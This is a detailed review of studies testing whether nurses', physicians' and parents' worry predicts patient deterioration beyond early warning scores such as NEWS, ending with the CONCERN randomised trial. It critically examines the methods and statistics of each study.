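These risks may be too low, because the study's own counts suggest a higher baseline. Nurses recorded 31,159 shifts, and there were 76 transfers to intensive care. At three shifts a day, that is a risk of about 0.7% a day, and the same likelihood ratio would then imply a risk of about 23% for a rating of 4. On either estimate, most patients whose nurse gave this rating, the highest on the scale, did not go to intensive care the next day.

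### Experience and agreement

Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations suspected by nurses in their first year, compared with 79% of those suspected by more experienced nurses (P = 0.04). This fits the common view that nurses learn to recognise deterioration by seeing it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses have good conditions for learning because they see the same patterns repeatedly and soon find out what happened to the patient.

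But first-year nurses may have had a lower threshold for raising the alarm. For the two groups to average 77%, first-year nurses must have raised roughly 12% to 21% of the suspected deteriorations, yet they filled in only about 7% of the forms. A nurse with a lower threshold will be wrong more often when she raises an alarm, but she may also miss fewer sick patients. The study can't distinguish a lower threshold from poorer judgement, because nobody looked for the cases each group missed.

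It is also unclear how often two nurses would worry about the same patient. In 611 patient-shifts, a charge nurse (an experienced nurse who oversees the unit) rated the patient separately from the bedside nurse. They agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. However, nurses rated only about 2% of patients as deteriorating at the start of a shift, and two people rating at random at that rate would agree about 96% of the time. The patients with two ratings may have been sicker than average, which would make chance agreement less likely, but the raw percentage is still not much evidence that nurses share a standard.

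### What the Mayo study leaves open

Romero-Brufau and colleagues never computed an early warning score for the patients in their study, so they can't show that nurses' worry adds to vital signs. They suggest that at least some of the Worry Factor's accuracy comes from something other than vital signs, because its AUROC is higher than that of most published early warning scores. But NEWS might have done just as well on these four units. Even if nurses had beaten it, they might have made better use of the same vital signs, which they could see when they gave their ratings.

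Transfer to intensive care is also a flawed measure of deterioration here, because worry could help cause the transfers it predicted. When worry rose to 2 or above during a shift, nurses called a clinician at least 93% of the time. The clinicians hadn't been told about the Worry Factor, but nurses were free to mention it and could convey alarm without giving a score. Rapid response calls are an even worse measure, since a worried nurse can make one herself.

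The study is therefore good evidence that worry is accurate. It has little to say about whether worry adds signal to a score.

### Worry and a score in the same patients

The Dutch team turned the list from its 2015 review into a bedside form, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS). Its nine indicators correspond to the first nine groups in the table of signs. Nurses recorded separately whether they were worried.

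*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports on 3,522 patients from three surgical wards of a Dutch teaching hospital. Nurses filled in the form every shift and whenever they were worried, and staff measured vital signs as usual. A bad outcome meant an unplanned admission to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, or an unexpected death. This happened to 102 patients (2.9%).

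The team's first analysis of these patients gave the following results:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| The nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score alone | 0.86 |
| The nine indicators and worry | 0.87 |
| The nine indicators and the early warning score | 0.91 |

Worry alone was accurate but did slightly worse than the early warning score. This tempers the Mayo comparison, in which worry seemed to do better than scores that other researchers had tested on other patients.

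The nine indicators predicted deterioration about as well as the score, and the two together did clearly better than either alone. So the nurses had information that the score lacked.

The nine indicators captured most of that information. Once they were in the model, adding the nurse's own statement that she was worried raised the AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.87. This small gain is a rough measure of how much a hunch adds beyond the signs a nurse can name. A hospital may still have reason to keep the worry question, because nurses may not fill in nine boxes every shift, and worry alone captured much of the same information with one.

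The combined model's performance is probably overstated, for two reasons. The model fits nine indicators to only 102 bad cases, and such a model usually performs somewhat worse on a new ward. More importantly, 97 of the 102 bad cases were admissions to a higher level of care and only five were deaths. A nurse who has just ticked "breathing" and "circulation" on a form can cite those concerns when she phones the doctor to ask for a bed, so the indicators may help bring about the admissions they are meant to predict.

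### Patients with nearly normal vital signs

Worry would be most useful in patients whose scores are too low to trigger a call, but an overall AUROC doesn't show whether it helps there. Douw and colleagues therefore divided the surgical patients by early warning score, which comes close to testing directly whether worry adds signal. Among patients with only slightly changed vital signs, nurses had recorded worry significantly more often for those who went on to deteriorate than for the control group, and the same was true of the indicators.

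*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) looks at patients whose vital signs were entirely normal. Over one year on three surgical wards, nurses took 46,571 sets of measurements, of which 18,727 were normal. They expressed worry at 605 (3%) of the normal sets and called the attending physician 62 times. More than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention.

Without a nurse's worry, doctors would have had no particular reason to visit these patients, whose vital signs were normal. If more than 31 of them needed treatment, nurses noticed real problems that the score would have missed. This evidence is limited, though, because nobody called a physician to a comparable group of patients who had normal vital signs and hadn't worried a nurse, so we can't know how many of them would also have needed treatment. Doctors called to the bedside may also be inclined to find a reason to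 intervene. The study could not determine whether nurses overused medical help.

The Dutch nurses called about only 10% of the normal patients who worried them, whereas the Mayo nurses called about 93% of patients whose rating rose to 2. Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. A Mayo nurse who gave a 2 was stating that the patient was deteriorating, while a Dutch nurse could tick "worry" and decide to look in again later. Worry figures from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare, even when the forms use the same word.

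### Where there is room for worry to help

Torvik and colleagues' study of a Norwegian hospital gives some idea of which patients a score tends to miss. In the day before transfer, NEWS reached 5 or more in 64 of 75 patients with respiratory failure and 34 of 41 with sepsis. These conditions disturb breathing, temperature and blood pressure, which NEWS measures. But the score stayed below 5 in 13 of 19 patients with internal bleeding and 13 of 17 with kidney or electrolyte disease (electrolytes are blood salts such as potassium).

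A nurse might well notice some of these conditions. Pallor, clammy skin and restlessness are on the list of worrying signs, and all of them can accompany bleeding. But dangerous potassium levels are usually found by a blood test, which a worried nurse would have to get someone to order. Torvik and colleagues estimate that something other than NEWS was probably the main influence on the decision in 69% of the transfers. They didn't record nurses' worry, so nobody knows how much of that 69% it accounts for.

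### An intuition scale against NEWS

*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison with NEWS. The scale has nine items: whether the patient is less able to express themselves, feels unwell, has an altered facial expression, is lethargic, is restless, behaves differently, has an altered skin colour, has a staring or penetrating gaze, or is less responsive. The nurse scores each item 0, 1 or 2, and a total of 5 or more out of 18 counts as positive (Zhao, Zhao and Liu, 2024, *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*).

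Despite its name, the scale is closer to a structured examination than to intuition, because a nurse can describe every item on it, even though none requires equipment.

The study covered 313 patients on six wards of a Belgian hospital between December 2020 and February 2021. Ten of them died, had an emergency resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours of the nurse filling in the scale.

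| Rule | Patients flagged (of 313) | Bad cases flagged (of 10) | False alarms (of 303) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5 or more | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Intuition scale of 5 or more | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| Either | 38 | 10 | 28 |

The scale flagged nearly three times as many patients as NEWS, so comparing their sensitivities of 90% and 30% is unfair. The AUROCs avoid this problem, and the scale's is still higher, at about 0.97 compared with 0.83 for NEWS.

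Haegdorens and colleagues then put both scores into one model to test whether each added signal beyond the other. Among patients with the same NEWS, each extra point on the intuition scale multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 1.70 (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.13), so five extra points would multiply them by about 14. Each extra point of NEWS multiplied the odds by 1.16 among patients with the same intuition score, and the interval of 0.83 to 1.62 is consistent with no effect.

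Ten bad cases are too few to support the literal reading of this result, that a hospital with the intuition scale hardly needs NEWS. Catching nine out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, and catching three out of ten with anything from about 7% to 65%.

The sample is also unusual. Nurses filled in the scale at admission when they could, and could also fill it in when they were worried. Within a single day, 1.6% of the sample went unexpectedly to intensive care, about three times the daily rate at the Norwegian hospital. Of the patients with a positive result, 90% were planned admissions, compared with about a quarter of the others, though one would expect emergency patients to be sicker. The study seems to have included some patients because a nurse was already alarmed about them. If so, their NEWS scores, which nurses took about every eight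 hours, may have been older than their ratings on the scale.

All three patients who needed resuscitation calls and three of the four who died had positive results on the scale. These outcomes count in the study's favour because a nurse's worry doesn't cause a cardiac arrest the way it can cause a transfer, but the numbers are very small.

Haegdorens and colleagues also asked whether a hospital should use the scale alone or call the team if either score reached 5. They compared the two rules by net benefit, which counts the bad cases a rule catches and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If a hospital is willing to see N patients to find one bad case, it accepts N − 1 false alarms for each catch, so the penalty for each false alarm is 1/(N − 1) of a catch. Compared with the scale alone, the either-or rule catches one more bad case and raises six more false alarms. It is therefore better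 when 6/(N − 1) is less than 1, so the crossover point is N = 7, as the researchers report, and the either-or rule is better above it.

In practice, the choice depends on how busy the rapid response team is. The calculation is more useful than the number 7, which depends on a single patient whom NEWS caught and the scale missed.

### A null result

*Relationships between the National Early Warning Score 2, clinical worry* (Hwang and Chin, 2020) compared NEWS2 with a composite score for clinical worry in a random sample of 732 medical records. Both scores predicted unexpected death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer within the next 24 hours. But after the researchers adjusted for other patient, treatment and hospital characteristics, only NEWS2 was related to the patient's outcome at discharge.

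This counts somewhat against added signal, but it is hard to interpret because a patient's condition at discharge depends on everything that happens after the assessment. A nurse may be right to worry that a patient is getting worse tonight, but that worry may have little to do with how the patient is two weeks later, particularly if it brought a doctor in time. NEWS2 may do better over that period because it reflects how ill the patient is overall. The records may also contain only part of the worry, since reviewers can't score worry that nurses didn't write down.

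### Bedside signs in patients who are already very ill

If nurses' worry predicts outcomes mostly because of signs they can name, those signs should predict outcomes even when nobody asks whether the nurse is worried. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, using data from a 450-bed Californian hospital between 2013 and 2018. When the rapid response team reached a patient, the team's nurse recorded vital signs and answered fixed questions about the patient's breathing and skin before the team intervened. The researchers later calculated NEWS from the same visit.

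They analysed 4,581 patients, of whom 224, or 4.9%, died within 24 hours. Eight observations helped predict those deaths:

| Observation | Odds of death multiplied by | Also in NEWS? |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 4.9 | No |
| Extra oxygen | 3.2 | Yes |
| Slow capillary refill | 2.7 | No |
| Body feels cold, wholly or in part | 2.5 | No |
| Laboured breathing | 2.5 | No |
| Altered mental state | 2.5 | Yes |
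| Dry skin | 1.9 | No |
| Ashen, blue or mottled skin | 1.6 | No |

Each figure is adjusted for the other seven observations. To measure capillary refill, the nurse presses on a fingertip for at least five seconds, lets go and times how long the colour takes to return. More than three seconds counts as slow.

Together, the eight observations had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for NEWS. A model using four of them (altered mental state, laboured breathing, slow capillary refill and cold skin) reached 0.75. Of the 520 patients with none of those four signs, 2 died within 24 hours, compared with 116 of the 857 patients with two or more.

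Using death as the outcome largely avoids contamination. The vital signs and the observations also came from the same time, so neither had the advantage of being more recent. But the study measured observations rather than worry, and a nurse from the rapid response team made them after someone else had already called about the patient.

This comparison puts NEWS at a disadvantage because every patient had triggered a call, and 93% had a NEWS of 5 or more, with an average of 9.4. With nearly everyone sick, the sample can't show how well NEWS separates sick patients from healthy ones. Sebat and colleagues cite over 8 million published observations in which 1.78% of patients with a NEWS of 5 or more died within 24 hours, compared with 0.06% of those below 5. Even in their sample, only 1 of the 308 patients with a NEWS below 5 died within 24 hours. On that evidence, a low NEWS was about as reassuring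 as the absence of the four signs, though fewer patients had a low NEWS.

The comparison also gave the observations a statistical advantage. The researchers chose the eight observations from a list of ten because they predicted death in these patients, then fitted their weights to the same patients. NEWS used weights that others had set years earlier. Sebat and colleagues warn that their model may be overfitted, or too closely tailored to one hospital's data. The hospital had also trained its nurses for years to examine patients in this way, so nurses elsewhere may not record the signs as reliably. The analysis left out 29% of the team's calls because of missing data, and the excluded calls included a somewhat higher share of patients who died.

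Two of the eight observations, extra oxygen and altered mental state, are already in NEWS. Jaundice, the strongest predictor, may reflect long-standing liver disease more than a change that a ward nurse could catch early. The others mostly describe the skin and the effort of breathing, which are also among the signs nurses mention when they explain their worry, so it is plausible that worry contains information that NEWS lacks. But Sebat and colleagues didn't test a model that combined NEWS with the observations, so their result shows which did better alone, not how much one would add to the other.

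### Which claims the evidence supports

Nurses' worry predicted deterioration accurately in these studies, though results differ on whether it was more accurate than an early warning score. The evidence that worry adds information to the score is reasonable but depends heavily on the Dutch surgical wards. The Belgian study had a similar result, based on ten bad outcomes. In both studies, a list of signs that nurses had looked for clearly added to the score. A hospital that simply asks nurses "are you worried?" can expect some of the same benefit, but probably less.

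| Study | Is it accurate? | Is it more accurate than the score? | Does it add signal to the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Brufau and colleagues: worry, 0 to 4 | Yes; AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for transfer | Not tested on the same patients | Not tested |
| Douw and colleagues: worry and nine indicators | Yes; 0.81 for worry, 0.85 for the indicators | No; the score reached 0.86 | Yes; 0.91 for indicators and score together, but nearly all bad cases were transfers |
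| *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*: worry with normal vital signs | Partly; over half of 62 calls led to necessary treatment | Not tested | Suggestive, but with no comparison group |
| Haegdorens and colleagues: nine-item intuition scale | Yes | Yes; 0.97 against 0.83 | Yes, but with only ten bad cases |
| Hwang and Chin: worry score from records | Yes, over 24 hours | No clear answer | No link with outcome at discharge |
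| Sebat and colleagues: eight observations, not worry | Yes; 0.79 for death | Yes, among patients the team had already come to see | Not tested |

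## Do physicians' impressions and families' worries add to the scores?

Ward nurses often look after the same patient for days, but emergency-department staff have to judge a stranger within minutes. Researchers call the staff's overall impression "gestalt" and usually record it as a single rating. Families have known the patient for years but may never have seen a serious illness. Most studies of emergency staff and families compare a person's judgment with a score, but don't put both into one model as the Dutch and Belgian studies of nurses did.

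### Emergency staff and early warning scores

*Recognition of Critically Ill Patients by Acute Healthcare Providers* (Kuit, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) studied 800 adults who arrived by ambulance at two emergency departments in Amsterdam. Ambulance staff, emergency nurses and physicians predicted how each patient would fare, and the researchers calculated MEWS. Within three days, 113 patients became critically ill, meaning they died, went to intensive care or had another serious event such as a heart attack. The AUROC was 0.81 for emergency nurses' predictions and 0.85 for physicians', compared with 0.73 for MEWS.

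The staff raised far fewer false alarms than MEWS. A MEWS of 3 or more flagged 30% of the patients who did not become critically ill, while emergency nurses and physicians each flagged about 3%. But the nurses and ambulance staff missed more of the critically ill patients than MEWS did.

Nobody combined the predictions with MEWS, but staff who clearly outperformed it on the same patients must have known something it left out, because someone using only the score could at best match it (assuming that risk rises steadily with the score). That extra information may simply have been the ambulance crew's account of what had happened.

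Candel and Veldhuis (2025) reanalysed 774 of these patients in *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt*. They tested the International Early Warning Score (IEWS), which combines vital signs with age and sex, and a version that also included frailty. Staff had rated how ill each patient was, from 0 to 3, after the ambulance crew's handover. The table shows AUROCs.

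| Outcome | Ambulance staff | Nurses | Doctors | IEWS | IEWS and frailty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical illness in 3 days, all patients | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Critical illness in 3 days, lower-acuity bays | 0.68 | 0.74 | – | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Death in 28 days, all patients | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Death in 28 days, lower-acuity bays | 0.65 | 0.63 | – | 0.66 | 0.68 |

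The staff's large lead appears only in the first row. Among the 551 patients in lower-acuity bays, the nurses were slightly ahead of the score on critical illness and slightly behind it on death. Candel and Veldhuis suspect that staff were partly predicting who would be sent to intensive care rather than judging how ill the patients were. This would contaminate the outcome, because being sent to intensive care is a large part of the definition of critical illness. The patients in the resuscitation and trauma rooms may also have been easier for a person to judge, so leaving them out removed the staff's advantage.

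The doctors' figures deserve little weight because about three-quarters of the ratings behind them didn't come from doctors. Doctors didn't attend the handover of patients whom a general practitioner had sent in, so their ratings were missing for 577 of the 774 patients. The researchers filled the gaps with a standard technique, a statistical model that drew on the other staff's ratings and on the outcome itself.

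IEWS was also a weak score to compare against. It is newer than MEWS and has a better statistical basis, yet it did worse on nearly the same patients (0.64 against 0.73). Candel and Veldhuis point out that IEWS relies on age, which may matter less among people who arrive by ambulance at a specialist hospital, where even young patients are often in danger. In an earlier Dutch cohort of 95,553 emergency patients, IEWS had predicted deaths well.

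### Physicians and infection

Physicians did much better than the usual screening tools at recognising sepsis. Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, asked 59 senior physicians at an American hospital to rate the chance of sepsis from 0 to 100 in critically ill patients who had arrived 15 minutes earlier. They analysed 2,484 encounters, leaving out patients with injuries or an obvious diagnosis. In 11% of these, the patient left hospital with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis.

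The physicians' AUROC was 0.90. MEWS and three sets of criteria that hospitals use to screen for sepsis scored between 0.66 and 0.67. But a model that the researchers built from the hospital's own data reached 0.84, closing about three-quarters of the gap. Most of the physicians' lead over the standard tools was therefore due to how crude those tools are. The physicians still led the model by 0.06, but the study doesn't show whether combining the two would have worked better than either alone.

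Morgenstern (2024), who admits to a bias against decision tools, believes the result but lists serious weaknesses in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*. The charts contained enough data at 15 minutes to calculate MEWS for only 59% of patients, and one of the other tools for only 2%. Missing data can't fully explain the tools' poor performance, because the one tool that could be calculated for everyone did no better. Asking physicians about sepsis may also have reminded them to consider it.

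The use of the final diagnosis as the outcome is a bigger problem. Some patients may have developed sepsis days after arriving, which would make a correct early rating look wrong. On the other hand, a physician who suspects sepsis orders the tests and writes the notes that later doctors use to make the final diagnosis, so early suspicion may make a sepsis diagnosis more likely. Physicians gave low ratings to ten patients who were eventually diagnosed with sepsis, but Morgenstern notes that all ten received antibiotics in the emergency department. Physicians evidently act on much weaker suspicions than the 50% that the study counted as a positive answer.

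A Swiss study determined the outcome more carefully. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, asked physicians in Basel about 444 patients with signs of infection and a NEWS of at least 2. The physicians answered after a first look at each patient, before any blood tests or scans. Where laboratory tests didn't settle the diagnosis, experts who hadn't seen the physicians' answers decided it.

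Physicians predicted bacterial infection with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for NEWS and 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. NEWS wasn't designed to tell bacterial infections from viral ones, so its poor result is unsurprising. For death within 30 days, which is much closer to what NEWS is designed to predict, physicians scored 0.84 and NEWS 0.83. Both figures include the patient's age and sex, which probably account for much of the accuracy.

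The physicians also overestimated the risk of death. They said that 82 patients had a better than even chance of dying within 30 days, and 16 of them died. Their answers were still informative, since they missed only 12 other deaths among more than 300 patients. The yes-or-no format probably limited their predictions too, because it couldn't separate a patient with a 5% risk from one with a 40% risk, while NEWS allowed finer distinctions.

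In these studies, physicians had a clear advantage in identifying what was wrong with a patient, but little advantage in predicting who would die. Their impressions could still add information to a score that predicts equally well, but none of these studies tested for this.

### A gut feeling after a reassuring examination

General practice offers a more direct test. For *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) recruited children with acute illnesses in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, the doctor separately recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether he or she had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

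Of the 3,369 children whom the doctors had assessed as not seriously ill, six later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| All | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The feeling was present in 33% of the bad cases and 1.3% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Acting on it would have meant 22 false alarms for each child caught, which is a small burden if the response is a second look or a follow-up appointment. Without the feeling, the risk fell only from 0.18% to 0.12%, so its absence gave little reassurance.

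The feeling counts as added signal because the doctors had already formed a judgement from the examination. But the estimate rests on two children. If the doctor had not been uneasy about one of them, the likelihood ratio would have been about 13, and the published interval runs from 7.9 to 82. The feeling was also compared only with the same doctor's yes-or-no impression. A score calculated from the child's pulse, breathing and temperature might have identified the same two children.

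Van den Bruel and colleagues also looked for what triggered the gut feeling. The odds of a gut feeling were 36 times higher when a parent thought the illness was different from earlier ones. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and a history of convulsions were also associated with it, but all the factors measured explained only about a third of the variation. Doctors did not always act on the feeling. Of the 21 children in the whole study who had serious infections, nine weren't referred at the first visit, and the doctor had a gut feeling about four of those nine.

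Two later studies are less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians were more likely to have a gut feeling that something was wrong when the child had signs they could name, such as pallor, fast breathing or crackling in the lungs. After adjustment for other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child had to come back. However, clinicians who had the feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. If that treatment worked, a child might not have to come back even though the feeling had been right.

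Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had serious bacterial infections. Doctors' gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of only 3.1. The paper calls this "not significantly predictive", but the confidence interval, from 1.9 to 5.1, excludes 1, so the feeling did carry some information. Doctors could have put most of that information into words, because in 21 of the 23 infected children who prompted the feeling, the doctor had also ticked a recognised danger sign.

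The difference between 25.5 and 3.1 is probably due more to differences between the children than between the doctors. Triage in Riga had already sent the mildest cases elsewhere, so many of the remaining children looked ill without having a bacterial infection, and doctors had a bad feeling about 16% of them. Doctors who had a bad feeling were nevertheless right 55% of the time in Riga and 4% in Flanders, because serious infection was much more common in Riga.

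Doctors' reassurance was also useful. They had a "sense of reassurance" about 46 of the children in Riga, and only two of those had a serious infection. Studies of concern rarely measure reassurance, though a hospital could use it to decide whom to see last.

### Parents who think their child is getting worse

The largest study of family concern was done in Melbourne and published in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health in 2025. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, by the study's researchers (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025), explains that staff at their hospital began asking parents and other carers "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs. Asking everyone avoids a weakness of schemes such as Martha's Rule, which rely on families to speak up.

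Staff recorded at least one answer for 24,239 children over 26 months, about a third of those eligible. Of the answers, 4.7% were yes, but staff asked each family about eight times on average, and 19.5% of families said yes at least once. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, on the paediatrics education site Don't Forget the Bubbles, takes the 4.7% as evidence that families were selective, but the 19.5% suggests they were less selective than that.

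Of the children whose carers were worried, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. These figures imply that carers were worried about 48% or so of the children who went to intensive care and 19% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.6. Carers' worry is therefore a useful signal, but much weaker than high worry among the Mayo nurses, which had a ratio of 17.8.

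The association between concern and intensive care remains after adjustment for abnormal vital signs, but it is considerably weaker. When there was concern, the odds of intensive care were 4.04 times as high before adjustment and 1.72 times as high afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). The adjustment also covered age, triage category, arrival by ambulance and several social factors. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* quotes Mills saying that a worried parent's child was "around four times more likely" to need intensive care, which is the figure before adjustment.

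Even 1.72 may be too high. The researchers recorded each vital sign only as normal or abnormal, which makes concern look more predictive than it would alongside exact measurements. Sicker children have their vital signs taken more often, which gives their parents more chances to say they are worried. The adjustments listed by Don't Forget the Bubbles don't include how often staff asked, or chronic illness, which could make parents more anxious and intensive care more likely. Staff also followed the hospital's escalation procedures when a parent was worried, so concern may have contributed to some of the admissions.

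Adjusting for triage category could have the opposite effect. A triage nurse decides how urgent a case is partly by listening to the parent, so the adjustment removes some of the parent's information along with the nurse's.

Results are mixed for outcomes that concern itself is less likely to cause. Concern was associated with 1.85 times the adjusted odds of needing a ventilator. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.02, but only about nine children died, so the interval (0.18 to 5.81) includes both much lower and much higher odds. Two of the researchers, in comments published by Don't Forget the Bubbles, describe concern as "strongly and independently associated" with all three outcomes, but their data don't support that for death.

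Among 1,898 cases with both a worried carer and an abnormal vital sign, the worry came first in 19% (roughly 360 cases), typically by about seven hours. This early warning is valuable, but in the other 81% the abnormal vital sign came first or at the same time.

Mills and colleagues also report that, after adjustment, concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign was. They suggest that parents and carers might be more effective than systems based on vital signs alone. That doesn't follow, because such systems combine several signs and the study didn't compare concern with a total score.

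Parents' answers were much less informative in Riga than in Melbourne. Urbane and colleagues asked parents in Riga whether this illness was different from, or more severe than, previous ones. Parents said yes for 83% of the children with serious bacterial infections and 59% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Even that may overstate how informative their answers were, because some parents answered up to 48 hours after admission, when they may already have known the diagnosis. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference from Melbourne. A feverish child in an emergency department is quite likely to be having an unusual illness, whereas parents in Melbourne were asked whether their child was "getting worse", a change they were watching themselves.

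There is less evidence about adults' families. In *Patient or caregiver concerns for clinical deterioration are associated with critical illness*, Park, Crabtree and colleagues (2026) report this association in older hospital patients and note that earlier evidence for this age group was limited.

### Contact, training and knowing what is normal

Long contact with a patient doesn't seem necessary for an accurate impression. Physicians in the American sepsis study did very well after 15 minutes, and waiting until 60 minutes made no meaningful difference. In Amsterdam, ambulance staff had been with the patients longest but were less accurate than the nurses who had just taken over, though the nurses had also heard the crew's account and had a better view of what the hospital was about to do. Time at the bedside probably matters more for noticing a change than for judging how ill someone looks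 on arrival, which is mostly what these studies tested.

In Flanders, each extra year of experience made a doctor about 5% less likely to have a gut feeling that conflicted with the examination, but experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to recognise the signs behind the feeling and include them in their ordinary assessment.

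Riga at first seems to show that seniority helps. The likelihood ratio was 4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees. But the certified paediatricians also had the feeling less often:

| | Infected children flagged | Other children flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified paediatricians | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 62 (8%) | 4.9 |
| Trainees | 14 of 23 (61%) | 14 of 54 (26%) | 2.4 |

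The trainees raised more false alarms and missed fewer infections. Much of the difference could therefore come from a different threshold for raising concern, as with the first-year nurses at the Mayo Clinic. A hospital that ignored junior staff's concerns because they are less often right would miss some of the cases that senior staff also miss.

Unlike emergency staff, families know what is normal for the person. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that gut feeling depends mainly on knowing what is normal, and less on knowing the dangerous disease. But the Riga results suggest that recognising a departure from normal isn't enough, because many harmless illnesses also make a child seem unlike themselves. A doctor has seen hundreds of those illnesses and parents only a few.

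This may be why the Flemish doctors' gut feelings were so informative. The parent noticed that the illness was unusual for this child, and the doctor judged whether that was worrying by comparison with other sick children. The study wasn't designed to separate the two contributions, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

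## Do patients do better when concern is built into the warning system?

None of the studies of nurses, physicians and families tested whether patients benefited from someone's concern. An accurate warning can fail to help because the doctor already knows, doesn't act, or acts too late. To measure benefit, researchers have to compare outcomes between patients whose ward includes concern in its warning system and similar patients whose ward doesn't.

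Hospitals have tried three ways to build concern into the warning system. They have used software to infer concern from nurses' charting, let nurses raise or lower a patient's score, and given staff and families the right to call for help directly.

### Inferring concern from nurses' charting

A worried nurse behaves differently, and the hospital's computers record much of that behaviour. CONCERN, a system developed by researchers at Columbia University and several other institutions, estimates a patient's risk from those records. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives some examples. A nurse who has noticed something subtle may take vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them every six. Another may withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 and is usually near 90,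 even though a pulse of 60 earns no points on NEWS. The system also takes account of assessments and treatments at unusual hours.

Every hour, the software uses the last 24 hours of each patient's record to rate the risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red. The rating appears as a coloured icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Staff can click on the icon to see which factors drove the rating and how it has changed over three days, but it doesn't interrupt their work.

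CONCERN is designed to draw on clinicians' suspicions, which Epic's sepsis model seems to do unintentionally. CONCERN is therefore not an independent check on the nurses, but it can show a doctor what their behaviour implies. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, an earlier paper on the system, explains that nurses write down their concerns throughout the record but other staff rarely look at them.

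This design could create a feedback loop in which a nurse who sees a red icon checks the patient more often, which keeps the icon red. The researchers thought charting might change once software was reading it, and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim analysis at one of the two sites, they decided the model needed no updates.

### The CONCERN trial

The trial took place in two health systems in the northeastern United States between 2020 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, including 21 intensive care units, either to display the icon or to continue as usual. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a preprint of the 2025 paper, gives the counts for 60,893 hospital stays:

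| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |

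A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups. The ratio of 0.644 means that patients on CONCERN units were dying at a rate about 36% lower than patients on the other units. NEJM Clinician, summarising the published paper, calculates that a hospital would have to use the system for about 250 patients to prevent one death. Stays were also shorter, averaging 6.6 days instead of 7.2. (The preprint describes this as an 11.2% reduction, but its own figures imply about 9%.)

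Patients on CONCERN units were 24.9% more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly. In a randomised trial, these extra transfers count as an effect of the system, though they would bias a study of its accuracy. The system could save lives this way, since patients may have reached intensive care while treatment could still help them.

A 36% reduction in deaths is very large for a coloured icon, and parts of the design may have exaggerated it. The researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If the icon prompted a ward to send a patient to a usual-care intensive care unit, and the patient died there, the death was counted in the usual-care group. The preprint also describes the deaths counted as those that were a patient's "first negative event", which may mean that deaths after a transfer were left out.

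These rules probably can't explain the whole result. The hazard ratios imply about 100 more transfers and about 100 fewer deaths in the CONCERN group, so the benefit would disappear only if nearly all the extra patients transferred had died in intensive care.

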